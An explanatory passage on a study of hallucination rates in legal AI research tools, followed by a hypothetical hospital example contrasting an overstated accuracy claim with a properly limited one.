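The legal tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis product, did best, with 65% of its responses accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools.

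The third tool, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, shows why a low hallucination rate should be read alongside the share of incomplete responses. It hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its responses were incomplete, meaning that it refused to answer or gave no proper source. If both tools hallucinated on about 17% of all questions, hallucinations appeared in more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's complete responses and about 21% of Lexis+ AI's.

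The ambiguity of the word "hallucination" explains part of the gap between the claims and the results. LexisNexis's promise was about linked citations, but a link can lead to a real case even when the answer citing it is wrong. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied a legal standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who took "hallucination-free" to mean "correct" could have given a client outdated advice. The companies often left the term undefined in their marketing, so customers could not tell which errors the promise covered.

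The study used only about 200 questions, so a 17% hallucination rate has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. The researchers also designed the questions to reveal weaknesses, so lawyers may see fewer errors in everyday work. The companies may have improved their products since 2024 as well. Even with these limits, a few clear hallucinations are enough to disprove the original claims that there would be none. To predict how often a law firm would see hallucinations, researchers would need a random sample of that firm's own questions.

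### The same result as a weak claim and a limited one

Suppose a hospital tests version 3.2 of a medical assistant on 1,200 questions about drug doses for adults. The hospital draws the questions at random from those its staff asked in September and October 2026, with no two about the same patient. The assistant declines to answer 150. Two pharmacists check the other 1,050 answers and find 4 false and the rest correct.

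The developer could advertise the result like this:

> Our assistant is 99.6% accurate in medicine.

The arithmetic is right, since 1,046 of the 1,050 answers were correct. But the test covered only adult doses, while the claim is about all of medicine, including diagnosis and summarising records. The claim also leaves out the questions the assistant declined to answer. Counting those, it correctly answered only 87% of the questions staff asked. A buyer can't tell from the claim which version the hospital tested, where the questions came from or how much chance might have affected the result.

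A properly limited claim is longer:

> In November 2026, we tested version 3.2 of the assistant on 1,200 questions about adult drug doses, drawn at random from those that staff at one hospital asked in September and October. The assistant answered from memory, using the hospital's standard instructions. It declined 150 questions and answered 1,050, and two pharmacists found 4 of those answers false. We are 95% confident that fewer than 0.9% of its answers to such questions are false. We have not tested other subjects, tasks, hospitals or versions.
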